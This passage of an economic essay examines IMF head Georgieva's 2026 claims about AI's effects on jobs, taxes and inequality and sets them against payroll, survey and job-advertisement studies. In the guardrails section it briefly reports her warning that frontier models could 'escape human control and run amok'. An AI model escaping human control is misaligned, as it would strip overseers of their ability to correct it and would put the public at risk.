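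The argument depends heavily on timing and on where the profits end up. If wages fall behind before productivity picks up, the government has several years of weak revenue first. A country whose firms rent their AI from foreign companies could lose wage taxes while most of the new profit is earned, and perhaps taxed, abroad. This would hit countries outside the supply chain hardest, though Georgieva made the two points separately.

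Governments also have little room to borrow. In Singapore she said that public debt was at its highest since the Second World War, and the IMF expects it to pass 100 percent of world output before 2030. She called advanced economies, led by the United States, the "worst offenders". Interest rates on American, German and Japanese government bonds were at their highest since 2007, 2009 and 1996 respectively. The AI boom adds to the problem. She listed the build-out among the causes of persistent inflation and recommended that many central banks lean towards higher rates.

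### Her advice on taxes and workers

In her October post Georgieva asked governments to re-examine their medium-term budget plans with AI in mind. She wanted tax systems that neither excessively favour automation nor impede it. A tax system favours automation if, for instance, a firm pays social contributions on every employee but can deduct the whole cost of software at once. The firm may then buy the software even where a person would do the job as cheaply. A special tax on AI could impede automation by discouraging firms from adopting tools that raise output. In Dubai in February she had warned only against favouring automation.

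The IMF's 2024 staff paper on fiscal policy and generative AI, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, took a similar position. It advised against special taxes on AI and urged governments to reconsider corporate tax incentives that encourage firms to replace workers. But it also recommended stronger taxation of capital income in general, which addresses the problem she described more directly. Removing a tax break for software makes the choice between a worker and a machine fairer, but it does little to protect revenue if wages are still taxed at 40 percent and capital at 20, because the government still loses revenue whenever income shifts from wages to capital.

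For workers she recommended training, unemployment insurance and a labour market flexible enough for firms to recruit the people they need. She had made most of these recommendations before. The reasoning is that some displaced workers will move to more productive firms and end up better off, so governments should support people while they move rather than keep them in their old jobs. On the 16 October panel, Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, gave a political reason for the same policy. He said freer trade had brought large overall gains, but many millions of people lost their livelihoods, and "without a system to help them cope with the loss you get a backlash".

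Georgieva asked governments to cut deficits and also to pay for infrastructure, skills and protection for the most vulnerable, but she left open how they could afford this. She wrote that policymakers "will need to make hard choices", without saying which of these goals highly indebted countries should give up first.

### Who should build the barriers

Georgieva had asked for guardrails since 2024, but by October 2026 she wanted them to address more than jobs. In Singapore she listed among AI's perils "frontier models threatening to escape human control and run amok". Frontier models are the most capable AI systems. On the 16 October panel she compared AI developers to Formula One drivers racing on a track without barriers to protect the crowd. She said the industry might be giving humanity its biggest gift, but "if the car runs over people, that gift may not be ...".

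She proposed fairly modest safeguards. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, paraphrases her as saying that industry self-regulation was appropriate because governments were poorly placed to oversee such a fast-changing sector. According to the report, she also said that companies should involve society in this self-regulation, and that the countries with the biggest AI sectors, including the United States, China and India, should take part along with countries in the supply chain. Ge (2026), in *AI宛如高速夜行、没有刹车的F1赛车*, an account for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that she wanted the leading AI-producing countries to bring the top companies together to agree on limits.

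One practical reason to start with these countries is that they have the most influence over the companies and the equipment. But the proposal gives no clear place to the countries that the boom is bypassing, although Georgieva had spent much of the month warning about them. In her 2024 essay, she had asked for shared global principles. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the agreed limits.

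Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, sat on the panel and thought she had understated the danger. He called it "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars", and said that governments regulate his children's toys more than the systems he works on. Anthropic tests its models and publishes details of the tests, but Clark did not think this should be completely voluntary, and said "it cannot only be companies making these decisions". When asked, he said he favoured regulation by the countries that produce AI. Ge reports that he also suggested letting a company test a system once and having many countries recognise the result, so that it would not have to repeat the work under each country's rules.

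Georgieva and Clark largely agreed on who should be involved but differed more on whether rules should be compulsory. Georgieva's point that governments know too little to write detailed rules is serious, but it is not enough to justify self-regulation. A government can require a company to test its models and publish the results without knowing how to build one. Clark's company and its competitors would all have to follow such rules, which would remove some of the commercial disadvantage of being careful.

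Erin Browne, an undersecretary at the US Treasury, made the opposite objection, saying that the IMF was too fixated on risks to the world economy and should give more weight to positive shocks such as AI. This is a little unfair to Georgieva, who credited AI with supporting growth in almost all of these speeches and estimated the future gains. Browne has a better case on tone, since reporters naturally put talk of tsunamis and cars flying into crowds in their headlines.

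### The joint statement and the APEC summit

Browne's government had also started to call AI "super intelligence", and Browne told Reuters that Washington was discussing the term with other IMF shareholders for a joint statement by the fund's steering committee. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, said he would keep calling it artificial intelligence.

The committee's chair issued the statement of 17 October after the members met in Bangkok. *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the statement used neither name and said "advanced intelligence technologies" had boosted investment and trade but also carried risks. The wording looks like a compromise on the name, and the substance partly supports both Browne's and Georgieva's positions.

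Georgieva described a broader agreement in her closing remarks the same day. Yicai's *国际货币基金组织总裁：秋季年会达成三项核心共识* (2026) reports her saying that participants generally saw a need for guardrails and for more cooperation between governments, companies and international bodies. Agreement on those needs does not settle who would write or enforce the rules.

On 19 November she told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders at their summit in Shenzhen, China, that the world faced "the fastest transformation in the history of humanity". Five weeks earlier she had called the same transformation slow-moving. According to MercoPress' *IMF's Georgieva at APEC* (2026), she urged countries to "quickly prepare" their digital infrastructure, labour markets and workers, and to guard against financial and cyber risks. She also said that 2026 was the first year in which AI had a tangible effect on world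 growth, and argued that AI was "here to stay" while the energy crisis would eventually pass.

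## How her claims compare with the evidence

Enough time has passed to check some of Georgieva's claims. The two-year period in Revill's report from Zurich ended in May 2026, and researchers have more than three years of data since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The two-year deadline

Whether AI had "affected" 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies by May 2026 depends on what the word means. If it means exposed, the claim was already true in 2024. If it means that people use AI at work, the United States came fairly close. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a household survey in which over 40 percent of employed people did so. But someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, so the figure is weak evidence of how much jobs have changed.

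If "affected" means lost, Georgieva's claim was wrong. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of American occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Only 5 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had changed their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In Southeast Asia, the International Labour Organization (ILO, 2026) found that employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing.

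American hiring was weak in late 2026, but AI is not the obvious cause. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell only because 178,000 people left the labour force. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, but waiters and warehouse staff are not especially exposed to AI. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said that with almost no net immigration, even the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

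The deadline passed without the wave of job losses that many readers of the Reuters report must have expected, which counts against Revill's paraphrase more than against Georgieva. By October 2026 her claim had become much looser. Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, paraphrases her as saying that AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate around 40 percent of the world's jobs "over time". This forecast is almost impossible to get wrong because it has no date and covers all three outcomes.

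The same data do not support her October claim that AI's net effect on jobs is positive. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over two years, but that may be because growing firms are more willing to spend on AI. The evidence suggests that AI's effect on total employment, whether positive or negative, is too small to detect.

### Exposure as a guide to job losses

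Exposure may be of limited use as a warning if the most exposed workers have not lost more jobs than others. LIRNEasia (2026), a research organisation in Sri Lanka, reviewed measures of exposure and noted that AI's effects still depend on a country's economic structure, infrastructure, regulation and share of informal work. The ILO found, for example, that clerical workers in Southeast Asia are highly exposed but many make little use of generative AI. An office that keeps its records on paper, or pays its clerks less than new software would cost, may change little even if AI could do the work well.

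American payroll records suggest that exposure to AI by itself predicts falling employment mainly for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent for workers aged 22 to 25 and grew by about 10 percent for those aged 35 to 49.

How people use AI mattered more. The researchers used data on requests to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and separated those that hand over a task (automation) from those that ask for help with one. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of automation was one standard deviation above average. Requests for help had no such link. This supports the IMF researchers' decision in 2024 to score complementarity separately. It also suggests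 that Georgieva's most repeated figures, 40 and 60 percent, are less informative than the split within them.

### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also provide the best evidence for Georgieva's worry about entry-level jobs. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, then compared employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups with that in the other three.

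For every 100 young workers in November 2022, the exposed groups had about 89 by June 2026 and the others about 110. The shortfall is what the exposed groups lack compared with growing at the same pace:

shortfall = 1 − 89 / 110 ≈ 19 percent

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and is still widening. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which is close to what Georgieva described at Davos in January 2026. Older workers show no comparable gap. Her October statement that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" was therefore too sweeping for people starting out.

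Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent, because less exposed occupations grew. This growth is weak evidence for her remark about graduates serving coffee, because ADP's data include too few restaurants and shops and do not show what would-be analysts did instead.

Education, rather than AI, may explain part of the gap. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points, and was only weakly significant. The pandemic may have disrupted recent graduates' education, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may also be especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect, and the larger figure would be the better estimate.

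Another possible explanation is that occupations exposed to AI boomed early in the pandemic and were always likely to shrink back. The researchers estimate that young people's employment in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, has dropped by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020. Around 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal does not explain.

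Higher interest rates could also have reduced hiring. SIEPR cites two papers that found that hiring in exposed occupations fell after the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared. Yet adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the Stanford result. Remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only slightly in the ADP data, but another team, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much more of the gap.

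The biggest doubt is whether the pattern is as large outside ADP's customers, which tend to be bigger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large national survey, where it was not statistically different from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. AI probably explains part of the gap, though that part could be small, since the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and is concentrated where people use AI to automate.

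### Studies that find no effect

A Danish study gives the strongest reason for caution. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. This let them compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average effect on earnings larger than 2 percent. Another version of the research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, extends the result to early-career jobs.

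Early-career jobs in Danish occupations exposed to AI declined, but firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline. The same could be true in the United States, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not know which firms use AI.

The Danish results are limited because the records end in December 2024, seven months after the Zurich speech, and AI has improved greatly since then. The comparison between firms is also less clear because about 41 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to encourage chatbots used them anyway. If a firm stopped hiring juniors because it expected to adopt AI later, the researchers would count it as a non-adopter.

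Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution asked instead whether Americans had moved between occupations unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports broad stability over the 33 months from ChatGPT's release to August 2025. This is good evidence against mass displacement, but a weak test of Georgieva's claim about young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change in their jobs would hardly alter the overall mix of occupations.

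### Job advertisements in Asia and graduates in Singapore

The IMF's study of Asia and the Pacific, which Georgieva cited in October, offers more recent data. According to Lee (2026), in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, its economists used about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 economies, up to April 2026, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI in the same country, industry and month. Advertisements for the two groups moved together before ChatGPT's release, and then those for the more exposed group fell behind by nearly 10 percent.

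Georgieva's wording did not make clear that this is a relative decline. If advertisements for less exposed jobs rise from 100 to 120 and those for exposed jobs rise from 100 to 108, advertisements for exposed jobs are 10 percent behind even though they have grown. According to *IMF談亞洲徵才* (Lin, 2026), the IMF economist Divya Kirti gave programming as an example of the weaker group and jobs that depend on personal relationships as an example of the stronger one.

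The decline then stopped. China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) quotes Krishna Srinivasan, head of the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, as saying that it had "stabilized — even as AI capability has increased". He concluded that AI was changing work more than eliminating it. That is encouraging, but advertisements measure new hiring, while payrolls count everyone in a job. If hiring settles at a lower level, employment can keep falling behind for years as staff leave and firms replace only some of them. The Asian result is therefore compatible with the widening gap in American payrolls.

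Other vacancy data show a similar pattern in rich countries. In *The Uneven Impacts of Generative AI on Labor Demand Across Countries*, Yu and Huang used 555 million job advertisements from 84 countries up to mid-2025. In high-income countries, advertisements for the occupations AI could more easily replace fell by 5.8 percent relative to those for other occupations, after an adjustment for interest rates. Neither study separates beginners from experienced staff, so they support Georgieva's claims about exposed occupations more than her claims about young people.

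In Singapore, the share of new university graduates in full-time work fell from 79.4 percent in 2024 to 74.4 percent in 2025, according to figures from The Straits Times that Fore quotes. That is a large drop for one year, and Tharman had good reason to raise the problem of first jobs. But the figures don't separate graduates seeking jobs exposed to AI from the rest, and an ordinary hiring slowdown would also hit new graduates first, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

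### Wages, wealth and inequality

Georgieva says AI will probably worsen inequality, but in several experiments it helped weaker workers most. SIEPR describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by 30 percent among novices and less-skilled staff. The most skilled agents resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. AI also gave the most help to less experienced programmers and weaker writers. Georgieva herself cited similar call-centre results in November 2024.

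AI can also widen the gap between more and less skilled people. In a study of Kenyan entrepreneurs, the less skilled who were given an AI assistant earned lower revenues and profits than those who worked without one. Those with the assistant tended to follow generic advice that did not suit their business, while more skilled entrepreneurs picked out what was useful. AI seems to narrow gaps where it can supply a good answer and widen them where users have to judge the answer's quality themselves.

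Higher productivity does not necessarily mean higher pay. In the Danish survey, 98 percent of AI users said chatbots had not changed their earnings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, though their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most for high earners. These studies also cover only people with jobs. A tool can bring a novice's output closer to an expert's and still increase inequality if the firm then hires fewer novices.

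The IMF's 2025 working paper by Rockall and colleagues predicted narrower wage gaps and much wider wealth gaps, which is compatible with all of this. But in the paper, wage gaps narrow largely because AI takes over tasks from high earners, whereas in the experiments weaker workers improve. Governments would face very different problems in the two cases, even if a single measure of wage inequality moved in the same direction.

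The evidence for Georgieva's suggestion that AI would probably widen wage gaps is weak. Her argument about capital is stronger in principle, since owners of AI companies and data centres are wealthier than most workers. But none of the employment studies measures who receives the income from those assets, so settling the question will require data on profits, share ownership and tax returns.

Inequality between women and men deserves more attention than Georgieva has given it in her main warnings. The ILO found that the share of women in the occupations most exposed to AI in Southeast Asia is nearly twice that of men, largely because many women do clerical and administrative work. eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the United Nations, reports that 26.1 percent of workers aged 15 to 24 in Indonesia are exposed, compared with 21.1 percent of adults. These figures suggest that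 retraining programmes should try to reach women and young workers.

### Would her remedies work?

Some evidence supports retraining in general, but not yet for people displaced by AI. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes in 2018. Average effects were close to zero at first but improved two or three years after a programme ended, and programmes that built skills produced larger gains. If the same pattern holds for AI, governments would have to start retraining before the damage is obvious and pay for it for years before they could judge the results.

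A more immediate problem with training people to use AI is that only about 6 percent of firms ask for AI skills, by Lee's account of the Asian study. Those firms increased their hiring faster, but they may have been growing anyway. About 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, and the IMF's economists saw no movement from more exposed jobs to less exposed ones. Courses alone may not be enough to get people to make that move.

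In Denmark, 93 percent of workers used chatbots when their employers encouraged it and provided both tools and training. Support at work evidently gets people to use AI, but it had not raised their pay by the end of 2024. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for some users who changed occupation than for other Danish workers. These users were too few to affect the average, and people who change jobs successfully may differ from those who stay.

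Safety nets are less suited to the problem in the American data. Unemployment insurance generally helps people who have lost a job, and young Americans in exposed occupations mostly seem to have trouble getting one. Tharman's proposal to help graduates into first jobs addresses this more directly than Georgieva's advice, though it too needs testing, because a subsidy could pay firms for hiring graduates they would have hired anyway.

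Poorer countries also have to find the money. Campaign groups such as Oxfam and Human Rights Watch have long argued that IMF loan programmes push governments to cut the kind of public spending Georgieva recommends. The IMF replies that many of its programmes set a minimum for social spending, and that a government in a debt crisis would have to cut even more without a loan. Both can be true, because a minimum may protect existing payments to poor families without leaving anything for retraining or unemployment insurance. In October Georgieva promised continued IMF advice, training for officials and, where necessary, loans, but she did not say whether future loan programmes would allow for the new spending.

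### A jobs crisis or a financial crisis

The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik sees danger whether or not AI succeeds. If it delivers large productivity gains, he told Reuters in October 2026, many people in the affected sectors could lose their jobs. If it does not, the heavy investment in data centres could end in a costly financial correction. He said nobody yet knows which outcome to expect, AsiaOne reports.

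Georgieva has warned about both dangers, but Rodrik's framing shows how they are connected. Her extra half a percentage point of annual growth requires AI to change the way many people work, so she cannot count on the growth while treating the disruption as unlikely. Productivity could still rise slowly enough for people to change jobs without mass unemployment, and the employment data so far fit that milder outcome better than either crisis.

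The two crises could also happen together. Rainey credits AI investment with helping American manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, a month when total employment fell. If the investment stopped, some of those jobs would probably disappear, and firms that had already automated their clerical work would have little reason to undo it. Governments would then need to support both the factory workers and the clerical workers who had lost their jobs, with less tax revenue.
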